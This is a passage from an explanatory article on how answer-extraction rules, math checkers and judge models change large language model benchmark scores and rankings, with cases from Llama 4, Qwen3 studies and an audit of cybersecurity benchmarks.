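Some rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites in its default setting, where spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the rejections. It accepted 53.8% when set to read only plain expressions, so naming Math-Verify without its setting does not fully describe a test.

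A simple text comparison did better in this test, accepting 95.2%, even though Math-Verify brought large gains on Qwen3's answers. The mix of rewrites explains most of the difference. About half of the rewrites used to test Math-Verify changed only spaces or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected about 3% of the other half, according to Xin's figures, while the text comparison rejected about 5% of a slightly different selection. Real models do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the 79.9% does not estimate how many correct answers Math-Verify accepts on a benchmark.

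Wrong acceptances are rarer. In Xin's test, Math-Verify rejected every answer that was off by one, even when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A different checker accepted all the off-by-one answers in that range because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. But mathematical equality can be too loose a standard. For example, Math-Verify accepted x² − 2x + 1 where the reference was (x − 1)², while scorer B, which compares text, rejected it. If the problem asked for a factorization, scorer B was right, because the model gave the expanded form.

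Skywork compared five checkers before training its reasoning models and chose Math-Verify. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, and that parsing a reference answer can change its meaning. Skywork's code therefore first checks whether the extracted answer matches the unparsed reference as text, and calls Math-Verify's comparison only if it does not. This avoids some wrong rejections, but to find wrong acceptances, a person has to read a sample of the scored answers, including some from each model family. Hugging Face's announcement reports no such sample, so small gaps near the top of the new ranking could still come from formatting.

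## Llama 4 and reasoning models: finding the letter in a multiple-choice answer

Answer extraction can fail even on multiple-choice questions, which should be easier to score than mathematical ones because the harness only has to find a letter. In April 2025, an extraction rule that did not recognize one common phrase lowered a new Meta model's score on a widely read ranking by 7 points.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, ranked Meta's newly released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick on its Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gave their first index scores on April 7 as 36 for Scout and 49 for Maverick. By April 9, Artificial Analysis had started accepting replies of the form "The best answer is A" on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Scout's score rose to 43 and Maverick's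 to 50.

MMLU-Pro is a version of MMLU meant to be harder. It leaves out many MMLU questions that need knowledge but little reasoning, and it offers up to ten options per question instead of four. GPQA's science questions are meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine, and GPQA Diamond is a selected subset of them.

### How far Scout's scores must have moved

The index combined seven benchmarks at the time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4.1 vs. Llama 4 Scout* lists the other five as Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME and MATH-500, but gives no weights. If all seven counted equally and only the two multiple-choice scores changed, then

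index gain = (MMLU-Pro gain + GPQA Diamond gain) / 7.

If each benchmark counts for a seventh of the index, a 7-point rise in Scout's index requires an average gain of 24.5 points on the two benchmarks. The index scores are rounded, so the true rise could be between 6 and 8 points and the average gain between 21 and 28. If each benchmark counted for a sixth, the average gain would be 18 to 24 points. Under either weighting, the old rule gave Scout no credit for a correct answer on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the questions. It probably misread a larger share of replies, since some of the newly readable answers must have been wrong.

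With equal weights, Maverick gained about 3.5 points per benchmark on average, and at most 7. The same developer released both models on the same day, yet the same rule lowered one model's scores far more than the other's.

MMLU-Pro's own scoring code searches for "answer is" followed by a letter, so it would have extracted the A from "The best answer is A". Artificial Analysis must therefore have used a stricter rule, perhaps one that required "Answer: A".

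The revision probably moved Scout up several places, although The Decoder does not name the models it passed. The first chart showed 16 models on a scale from 24 to 53, so Scout's 7-point gain would cover three or four places if the models were evenly spread. *Independent tests*, a set of unsigned notes on the launch, puts Scout's first result behind Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B, whereas Meta had claimed the opposite. Neither account gives those two models' scores, so Scout may or may not have overtaken them after the revision. Maverick had been one point behind GPT-4o and drew level with it if GPT-4o's score stayed at 50. Maverick remained behind DeepSeek's V3.

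The correction also mattered to a dispute about whether Meta had reported its scores honestly, because the first results were well below those scores. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a hostile review on LessWrong, accepted that Artificial Analysis had confirmed Meta's scores, though only on the benchmarks Meta had chosen. The extraction rule cannot explain the models' poor results elsewhere. In a test of understanding long stories, for example, Scout's accuracy was 15.6% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 90.6%.

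Accepting "The best answer is A" seems right, because its meaning is clear. But a correction made for one developer's models can put others at a disadvantage. The fault was easy to notice with Scout because its score dropped a lot and Meta had published scores to compare against. If a less prominent model lost 2 points because it phrased its answers unusually, the fault might never be noticed.

### How Artificial Analysis checks answers now

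Artificial Analysis has since removed both benchmarks from its index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations, none of them multiple-choice. Several score computer code or completed office tasks. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open questions, a judge model checks each answer against the reference.

The company still uses regular expressions to find the answer letter in two multiple-choice tests that it reports separately, Global-MMLU-Lite with four options and MMMU Pro with ten. It gives all models instructions but no solved examples. Models without a reasoning mode can normally write up to 16,384 tokens, and reasoning models can write as many as their developers allow, so these limits should cut off few replies.

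The company's stated principle is to avoid unfairly penalizing answers that correctly follow its prompts, and it tries to do this with clear prompts, robust extraction and flexible checking. The principle does not cover a clear answer in the wrong format. If the 2025 prompt asked for "Answer: A", Scout did not follow it, and accepting the reply was more generous than the principle requires.

### Five rules on MMLU

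Reasoning models make the letter harder to find, because they may discuss every option before choosing one. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five such models on MMLU. Three were Qwen3 models with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, are small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 models. The researchers limited each reply to 4,096 tokens and compared five extraction rules:

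- Strict-match looks for fixed phrases such as "The answer is" and keeps the text that follows. It would miss Scout's "The best answer is A" because of the extra word.
- Flexible-extract looks for an option letter in brackets, from (A) to (D).
- Instructed-format adds a request to the prompt for an answer field containing only the letter, such as `"answer": "C"`, and then looks for that field.
- Answer-is-correct covers more phrasings than strict-match, including "the correct answer is B" and "B should be the answer".
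- Last-extract looks for a capital letter from A to D with no letter or digit next to it.

If a pattern occurs more than once, the rule takes the last match, in case the model corrected itself. A reply with no match counts as wrong.

The printed version of the strict-match pattern requires at least one more character after the answer, so it extracts "A" from "The answer is A." but an empty string from the same sentence without the full stop.

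The order of the models changed with the rule:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
| Flexible-extract | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
| Answer-is-correct | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |

The last two places in the bottom row are doubtful because they come from the paper's text, which conflicts with its tables. In the tables, R1-Qwen3-8B scores 77.6 with its best rule, answer-is-correct, and R1-Llama-8B scores no higher than 64.8 with any rule, so R1-Qwen3-8B should be fourth. This discrepancy does not affect the changes among the three Qwen3 models.

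No rule was best for every model. Answer-is-correct gave the highest scores for Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and R1-Qwen3-8B, while last-extract was best for Qwen3-8B and flexible-extract for R1-Llama-8B. Instructed-format follows the Qwen developers' recommendation for multiple-choice questions, but it was not the best rule for any Qwen3 model.

### One reply from Qwen3-32B

Jo and colleagues show a reply from Qwen3-32B for which the extraction rules give different results. The model states an answer during its reasoning, then writes "the correct answer is:" and puts the text of the option, without its letter, in a LaTeX box. That text includes the unit C.

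| Rule | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Strict-match | Nothing |
| Answer-is-correct | An answer from the reasoning, because the LaTeX commands hide the final one |
| Instructed-format | The text in the box, which does not match an option letter |
| Last-extract | The C of the unit, which it takes for option C |
| Flexible-extract | The model's final answer |

Questions that ask for the false statement can cause a different misreading. Suppose a model answers one with "B is correct and C is correct, so I choose D." Answer-is-correct would extract C, because it matches a phrase that normally introduces the answer.

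Some replies contain no final answer because they end before the reasoning is complete. This happened in between 2.8% and 6.8% of the models' replies, mainly because the model had begun to repeat itself. The best rule for Qwen3-32B marked 37.1% of its unfinished replies correct and found no answer in another 30.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the best rule accepts any isolated letter. It found no answer in only 4.4% of the unfinished replies and marked 42.1% correct, though some of those letters may have been options the model was still considering.

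### Asking the model once more

Jo and colleagues propose Answer Regeneration, which replaces the search for a phrase with another call to the model. The harness gives the model the original question, its reply and the word "Answer:", with reasoning mode off. For a multiple-choice question, the harness then compares the probabilities of the option letters, as in the original MMLU test. For an open question, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can extract.

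The table compares this method with the best of the five rules for each model on MMLU.

| Model | Best rule | Answer Regeneration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 3.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 4.0 |

Qwen3-32B moves from 1.7 points behind Qwen3-14B to 2.1 points ahead. With about 14,000 questions, both gaps are too large to be due to chance.

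The extraction method also changes how much reasoning appears to help. When the harness compared letter probabilities without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 78.4 and Qwen3-8B scored 72.2. With the best extraction rules, reasoning added 3.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 9.9 for Qwen3-8B. With Answer Regeneration, the gains were 8.7 and 11.1 points, so the rules missed more than half of Qwen3-32B's gain.

These scores would be misleading if the extra call mostly produced answers that the models had not already reached. To check this, the researchers took 300 cases in which a rule and Answer Regeneration disagreed, and labelled by hand the answer that the reasoning supported. Answer Regeneration matched these labels far more often than the rules did. This is good evidence that it extracts answers more accurately, although the researchers who labelled the cases had also proposed the method.

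Some of the gain may come from unfinished replies. Comparing four letters always produces a choice, so a model that reached no conclusion still gets a guess, whereas a rule that finds no letter gives no answer. For Qwen3-32B, unfinished replies can explain at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points, because they made up 2.8% of all replies and the best rule had already marked over a third of them correct. For the other four models, they could explain the whole gain. A fairer baseline would guess at random whenever a rule found no letter.

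This method needs a second call per question. In that call, the model rereads the question and up to 4,096 tokens of its own text but writes almost nothing, so it should take much less compute than the first. A smaller model can also read out the answers. With Gemma 3 1B, all five scores stayed within 1.3 points of those in the table.

The choice of the second model can affect the score. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8 when it regenerated its own final answers and 72.5 when Qwen3-8B regenerated them, perhaps because Qwen3-8B used some of its own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend that each model regenerate its own answers, but warn that a regenerated answer can differ from one the model stated explicitly. They did not test commercial models, for which letter probabilities are often unavailable.

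### Is an order with larger models ahead more credible?

Jo and colleagues also defend their method by noting that it ranks the three Qwen3 models by size on MMLU. Because larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same family, they conclude that the earlier order, with Qwen3-14B first, was probably an artifact of answer extraction.

The conclusion may well be correct, but an order by size is a poor test of an extraction method. Their own results include methods that pass the test while missing most of the correct answers:

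| Benchmark and method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict-match | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, Answer Regeneration | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, flexible-extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, Answer Regeneration | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

On GSM8K, strict-match ranks the models by size even though it marks fewer than 4% of their answers correct. It would be as credible as Answer Regeneration if extraction methods were judged only by whether they rank models by size.

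The argument is also partly circular. If testers choose a scoring method because larger models score higher under it, they cannot use its scores as evidence that larger models are better. They would also risk discarding true results, since a well-trained small model sometimes does beat a larger one. Even with Answer Regeneration, R1-Qwen3-8B scores 55.8 on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, about level with Qwen3-32B at 55.3. The two models were trained differently, so this does not contradict the claim about a single family.

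When a 14-billion-parameter model beats a 32-billion one from the same family, the unexpected order is still a reason to read a sample of the replies. But three findings support Qwen3-32B's lead on MMLU better than the general expectation that larger models score higher. The hand labels favoured Answer Regeneration. Letter probabilities without reasoning, which involve no search for a phrase, also put the models in order of size, with 78.4 for Qwen3-32B, 75.7 for Qwen3-14B and 72.2 for Qwen3-8B. And Qwen3-32B stayed first among the three with each of the eight models that the researchers used to extract the answers, although Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-14B by 0.1 points when they used R1-Qwen3-8B.

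### A rule and its prompt belong together

Jo and colleagues compared their MMLU-Pro results with scores published by Artificial Analysis, and extracted answers from their own models' replies using the same rules Artificial Analysis had used.

| Model | Published score | Same rules, new replies | Answer Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.8 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.4 | 59.2 | 72.6 |
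| Qwen3-8B | 74.3 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 40.7 | 66.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.3 | 42.3 | 43.6 |

The scores fell by 12 to 33 points, and R1-Qwen3-8B dropped from almost 20 points ahead of R1-Llama-8B to slightly behind it. This is most likely because the rules were meant for replies to a different prompt. Reproducing a published test therefore requires its prompt as well as its pattern.

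Answer Regeneration recovers most of the loss for four of the models, but only 1.3 of the 12 points lost by R1-Llama-8B. Something other than extraction must explain the rest. The researchers cite the more detailed prompts in the published tests as a possible cause. Their own 4,096-token limit is another plausible cause, since MMLU-Pro questions need more reasoning than MMLU questions.

### How often MMLU-Pro's patterns match

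Patterns work much better when the prompt tells the model how to finish. *ABCD* counted matches on MMLU-Pro for 13 models, with a prompt that asked them to end with a sentence containing "the answer is" and the full text of the chosen option. The harness used patterns adapted from MMLU-Pro's own and tried them in this order: "answer is", "answer:", the text of any option, and finally the last sentence of the reply.

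The "answer is" pattern matched over 95% of replies for ten of the models. The other three were lower:

| Model | "Answer is" | "Answer:" | Option text | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82% | 3.42% | 1.12% | 3.64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75% | 2.73% | 3.74% | 9.78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75% | 1.92% | 8.24% | 17.09% |

Many of the DeepSeek models' failures had a trivial cause, such as a missing space in the answer. The model in the last row, which Jo and colleagues call R1-Qwen3-8B, also gained the most in their MMLU-Pro test, 8.1 points, when Answer Regeneration replaced the harness's built-in rule.

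Qwen3-8B's results show how much the prompt matters. In *ABCD*, the "answer is" pattern matched 98.56% of its replies. In the other study, the model scored only 15.7% with strict-match, compared with 72.0% with Answer Regeneration. The two studies also used different patterns, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

The harness in *ABCD* passes the extracted text to a small model that picks the option closest in meaning, so that fewer points are lost to unusual formats. On a set of commonsense questions, this took under three seconds and added about 3% to the total running time. The method still depends on extracting the right sentence, and a high match rate does not guarantee that, because a pattern can match an option that the model being tested later rejects.

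## Pattern matching and judge models compared across many models

Jo and colleagues tested extraction rules on only five models, too few to show how common the problem is. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, April 2026) compared pattern matching with judge models across 36 instruction-tuned models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters.

The models answered questions from 15 benchmarks without being shown solved examples. Six benchmarks were multiple-choice, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, four required an answer from a passage of text, and five were mathematical. Each reply could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The prompt included an instruction to end with "Final answer: X", where X was the option letter, the exact words from the passage or the computed solution.

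The harness extracted the text after "Final answer:" and compared it with the reference. Multiple-choice answers had to match exactly, and Math-Verify compared the mathematical ones. The harness scored passages with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Extra words around a correct answer can lower the ROUGE-L score.

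A large judge model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5, then labelled each reply correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference answer. The researchers treated these labels as the truth. Eleven people checked a sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 annotations agreed with the judge.

### Answers not found and answers not matched

Pattern matching can miss a correct answer in two ways, and the study gives an example of each. In one, a question asks what "the ISA" in a passage is, and the reference answer is "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama-3 1B gave this name in a long sentence but left out the "Final answer:" line, so the harness had nothing to compare. In the other, Falcon-3 7B correctly solved a triangle problem and ended with `Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)`. The harness found the line but did not accept its contents as equal to the reference answer, 45. Math-Verify can normally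 read a boxed answer, so the harness may have passed the text to it incorrectly.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split each model's change in score into these two parts. The rows below are averages over the benchmarks of each type, and the ranks are out of 36.

| Model and type of task | Change in score | Answer not found | Answer not matched | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
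| Qwen-3 14B, multiple choice | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | down 13.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 70B, passages | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B, passages | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |

Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple choice, although it nearly always wrote the line the prompt asked for. The paper does not show these replies, but the model most likely wrote more than the letter, such as "A) GLUT4", which an exact match rejects. Its loss ranged from 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 38.6 on GPQA, where it fell 26 places.

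Llama-3 70B had the opposite problem on MATH, where the pattern found no answer in 92.1% of its replies, compared with 18.5% for the 8-billion version. Its score was 73.1 points lower with pattern matching than with the judge, and the replies with no extracted answer account for 71.5 of those points. The judge therefore marked about 78% of those replies correct, so the model had mostly solved the problems.

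These figures also test the earlier formula for a measured score, which assumes that unreadable replies are correct as often as readable ones. The assumption roughly holds for Llama-3 70B on MATH, since its judged accuracy must lie between 73% and 79%, but it fails for Qwen-3 32B on GPQA. The pattern failed to match 7.8% of Qwen-3 32B's replies, and only about a sixth of these were correct, compared with a judged accuracy of at least 38.6%. The model tended to leave out the answer line on questions it got wrong.

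### Rising with an unchanged score

Gemma-3 4B gained six places on multiple choice because models above it lost points. On MMLU, its score rose by 0.9 and it moved up seven places. Models lost a total of 71 places on this benchmark, and five models account for 57 of them: Qwen-3 32B (19), Qwen-3 14B (14), Llama-3 8B (9), EuroLLM 22B (8) and SmolLM 1.7B (7). As these five fell, models whose answer letters the harness could extract moved up.

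More generally, model A stays ahead of model B as long as

loss of A − loss of B < accuracy of A − accuracy of B.

On the passage benchmarks, for example, Gemma-3 4B lost 30.8 points but fell only 1.5 places. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points there but rose 6.5 places because many other models lost more.

### How far the whole order moved

Spearman's rank correlation, mentioned earlier, depends on how far each model moves. If d is the number of places a model moves and n is the number of models, then

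ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

An exactly reversed order gives −1. The formula squares each move, so one fall of ten places counts as much as a hundred moves of one place.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues list how many places each model gained or lost on every benchmark. The rank correlations calculated from these changes are about 0.93 on GSM8K, 0.92 on MATH, 0.86 on MMLU and 0.61 on GPQA. Most of the order on MATH survived even though scores fell a long way. All 13 models in the Qwen-3, Gemma-3, Phi-4 and OLMo-3 families lost between 27 and 33 points on MATH, so the gaps between them changed much less than their scores did. Llama-3 70B fell 16 places on MATH, which accounts for over 40% of the sum of squared rank changes.

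A high correlation describes the ranking as a whole, so it can hide a serious error about the particular model someone is considering. The correlation for MMLU is 0.86 even though Qwen-3 32B falls 19 places.

### A small model trained as a judge

Large judge models assess replies more flexibly than pattern matching does, but they need far more computation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore trained a small judge with 210 million parameters. It is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once. Given the question, the reply and the reference answer, it outputs the probability that the reply is correct instead of writing text. A reply counts as correct if this probability is above 0.5.

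The training data was about a million replies from seven of the benchmarks, labeled with Nemotron's verdicts. Training took about 20 GPU hours. The trained judge takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor, so it could score one model's answers to the 14,000 MMLU questions in about 47 minutes.

The table shows how often three methods agreed with Nemotron's labels. The middle method uses the small judge only when the pattern finds no answer.

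| Type of task | Pattern | Pattern, with judge as fallback | Small judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Passages | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The fallback saves computation but provides only a small part of the gain in multiple choice and passages. It cannot help when the pattern finds an answer but the comparison rejects it. For Qwen-3 32B on multiple choice, it could recover at most 0.5 of the 23.8 lost points.

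The small judge also worked on replies unlike those in its training data. It agreed with the labels on 98.6% of TruthfulQA replies, although it had not trained on that benchmark. When the researchers removed a model's replies from the training data, the judge's accuracy on that model's replies usually fell by less than a percentage point.

Other judges varied widely in how often they agreed with the labels. On MMLU, Qwen-3 14B agreed on 98.6% of replies, about the same as the small judge. JudgeLM 33B, a model built to evaluate other models, agreed on only 66.6%. Training Qwen-3 0.6B on the same data as the small judge raised its agreement from 50.2% to 94.3%. Like "five-shot", "scored by a judge model" is therefore an incomplete description of a test.

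The small judge did worst where replies often lacked a final line. Its results matched the labels on 77.7% of OLMo-3 32B's GPQA replies, half of which had no answer that the pattern could find. On the 30 AIME problems from 2025, its results matched the labels for only 17 of Ministral-3 3B's answers, compared with 24 for the pattern.

The AIME averages look better than this, partly because the problems are hard. The 36 models solved about 20% of the 2024 set, so a judge that marked every answer as incorrect would agree with the labels about 80% of the time. The small judge agreed 89.8% of the time and pattern matching 87.7%.

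### The limits of machine-made labels

All these accuracies measure agreement with another model. People disagreed with Nemotron in 80 of the cases they checked. The researchers attributed a third of these disagreements to answers that a reader could reasonably judge either way, 22% to long replies with several candidate answers, 19% to reading errors by the human, and 17% to reading errors by Nemotron.

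To estimate agreement with people, the researchers use a simple correction. If a is a method's agreement with the machine labels and h is the agreement between those labels and people, then

agreement with people = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

The second term covers cases where the method is right and the labels are wrong. With h = 0.975, the small judge's 97.7% on multiple choice becomes 95.3%, and the pattern's 88.8% becomes 86.9%. The judge's lead shrinks only from 8.9 to 8.5 points.

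The correction assumes that a method's errors are independent of errors in the labels. This is doubtful for a judge trained on those labels, because it may repeat their mistakes. Even if it repeated all of them, its agreement with people would be 95.2%, so the assumption hardly affects the average.

A bias towards particular models would matter more for a ranking. The paper reports human agreement for each benchmark, but not for each model. If the 3,212 annotations were spread evenly, each model would have about 89. An agreement rate of 97.5% on 89 replies has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a slight bias in the judge towards one model family's style could easily go undetected.

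On GPQA, pattern matching scored Apertus 8B 5.8 points higher than the judge did, which suggests scoring errors. A reply that ends with the reference letter is hard to call wrong, so either the judge rejected correct answers or the pattern accepted letters from replies that contradicted themselves. Errors of this size cannot explain Qwen-3 32B's loss, but they are a reason not to interpret differences of one or two points.

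### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

A better judge can improve only the steps after a model has written its reply. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) also examines the earlier steps. It audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. The ten models include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four smaller or older models specialized for cybersecurity.

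Each model took every benchmark under two procedures. The original procedure followed the benchmark's own documents and code as far as possible. This was often difficult because the documents left 36 of 72 settings undefined and gave contradictory information about eight more. The standardized procedure used a common harness with consistent rules for prompts, sampling and reply length, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers.

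A comparison of these two procedures mixes the effects of new replies and new scoring. To separate them, Berriche and colleagues define four scores for each model:

1. The original replies under the benchmark's own scoring rule.
2. The original replies under a common regular expression.
3. The standardized replies under the same regular expression.
4. The standardized replies under the judge.

Comparing scores 1 and 2 shows how well the regular expression reproduces the original ranking. Scores 2 and 3 differ only in the replies, and scores 3 and 4 differ only in the scoring method.

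Tests of individual settings show that either kind of change can transform a score.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Same replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench: the model no longer has to stop at the first line break | Qwen3.6 | 0.0 | 85.9 | no |
| SecEval: the limit rises from 5 to 16 tokens | GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 81.4 | no |
| CyberMetric: random sampling replaces the most probable token | Primus-Merged | 17.2 | 57.2 | no |
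| RedSage-Bench: the reply need only begin with the right answer | Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | yes |
| CTI-Bench: unreadable replies count as wrong instead of dropping out | Gemma-4 | 100.0 | 0.2 | yes |

GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% comes from error messages rather than answers. The service that ran the model rejected all 2,189 requests because they set a token limit below its minimum of 16. The harness saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D, and some of the letters it found happened to be correct.

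Gemma-4's score of 100% comes from a CTI-Bench task in which models must give the code of a software weakness. The harness could read only two of its 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The original rule divided correct answers by readable ones, which gave 2/2. Dividing by all the questions gives 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Neither figure is a useful estimate of the model's ability, since Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the same task under the standardized procedure.

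The prompts caused part of the problem. CyberMetric's prompt required models to always answer in the form "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 often copied the X instead of replacing it with the letter of its answer. It scored 4.0% with this prompt and 95.2% under the standardized procedure.

### New rankings in the audit

Average scores rose on all eight benchmarks under the standardized procedure, by between 1.3 points on CTI-Bench and 32.9 on CyberMetric. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks.

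Spearman's correlation between the original and standardized rankings was highest on CyberMetric, at 0.73. It was 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, the 100 computer security questions from MMLU. The table shows the scores and ranks on MMLU-CS, with asterisks marking the models specialized in cybersecurity.

| Model | Original | Standardized | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron* | 87 (1st) | 76 (8th) | −7 |
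| RedSage-Qwen3* | 81 (2nd) | 82 (6th) | −4 |
| Foundation-Sec* | 80 (3rd) | 76 (9th) | −6 |
| Llama-3.3 | 78 (4th) | 81 (7th) | −3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 (5th) | 87 (4th) | +1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70 (6th) | 90 (1st) | +5 |
| Primus-Merged* | 66 (7th) | 74 (10th) | −3 |
| Gemma-4 | 59 (8th) | 90 (2nd) | +6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 57 (9th) | 88 (3rd) | +6 |
| GPT-OSS | 36 (10th) | 86 (5th) | +5 |

The squared changes in rank add up to 242, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 242 / 990, or −0.47. The specialized models take the top three places in the original ranking but none of the top five in the standardized one. Anyone who used the original scores to choose a security model would probably have made a poor choice.

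With only 100 questions, the scores have margins of up to about 7.5 points, so the order of the first five models in the new ranking is uncertain. Larger shifts are more certain. Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places on any benchmark kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not regenerate the replies, so the resampling does not cover variation between runs.

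Answer extraction probably explains only part of the change on MMLU-CS. The researchers also scored the eight models with downloadable weights by letter probabilities, which need no extraction. Primus-Nemotron still led with 87%, followed by RedSage-Qwen3 with 85%, Gemma-4 with 66% and GPT-OSS with 49%. The standardized procedure also gave each model its own chat template and room to write, which may have helped the general models more. But scoring by letter probabilities can underrate a chat model, as it did with Qwen3-14B in Verma's test.

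### Re-scorings that barely changed the order

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested in the audit. To check whether it favoured its own replies, Berriche and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 judge the replies of the other nine models, including GPT-5.4, on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it judged itself, and it ranked first under both judges. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.98.

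People also checked a random sample of 80 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. In a sample of 120 difficult cases, the judge was right in 113. Its errors included giving credit for an answer that the model being tested had mentioned but not settled on.

Replacing one pattern with another can also leave the order almost intact. RedSage-Bench comes with three scoring rules for the same replies. One requires the whole reply to match the answer, another checks only its beginning, and the third searches for a letter with a regular expression. The scores for four of the ten models show how differently these rules can treat the same text:

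| Model | Whole reply | Beginning | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

The rankings of all ten models in the last two columns have a correlation of 0.99. GPT-OSS gains 25.4 points from the regular expression but remains last, because the next model is another 20 points ahead. The correlation between the first two columns is still 0.86, even though Primus-Merged gains almost 80 points, which moves it only from ninth place to seventh.

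Both patterns underrated the same models and produced nearly the same wrong order. Their agreement therefore does not show that either one extracted answers accurately. Under the standardized procedure, GPT-OSS averaged about 85% on RedSage-Bench and Gemma-4 about 87%, and Gemma-4 rose five places. A correlation between two scoring methods is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The agreement between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 is better evidence because different companies developed the two judges, but they may also share some errors.

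For comparison, changing the questions can also change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which sorts the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. The paper ranks 15 models on BenchHub's English questions, and 29.5% of the pairs of models change order between science and a category for art and sports. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is 0.705 − 0.295 = 0.41.

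Berriche and colleagues found lower correlations between tests of the same skill. Kendall's correlation between the CTI-Bench and AthenaBench rankings of models is only 0.29 for rating the severity of software flaws and 0.24 for identifying the attackers behind an incident. The benchmarks use different scoring rules. For example, only CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group of attackers. The two studies tested different models, and one of the attacker tests has only 50 questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, differences in scoring appear able to change model rankings at least as much as a change of subject does.

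### Should a format error count as a wrong answer?

Strict scoring can reasonably be defended because many prompts specify the exact output required, and a model that ignores this has failed part of the task. The CTI-Bench prompt for classifying weaknesses, for example, requires the last line to contain only the weakness code. Software that files reports by this code cannot use a reply without it, even if the analysis is sound. If a lenient judge scored the replies, people who need that format could not tell from the scores which models follow it.

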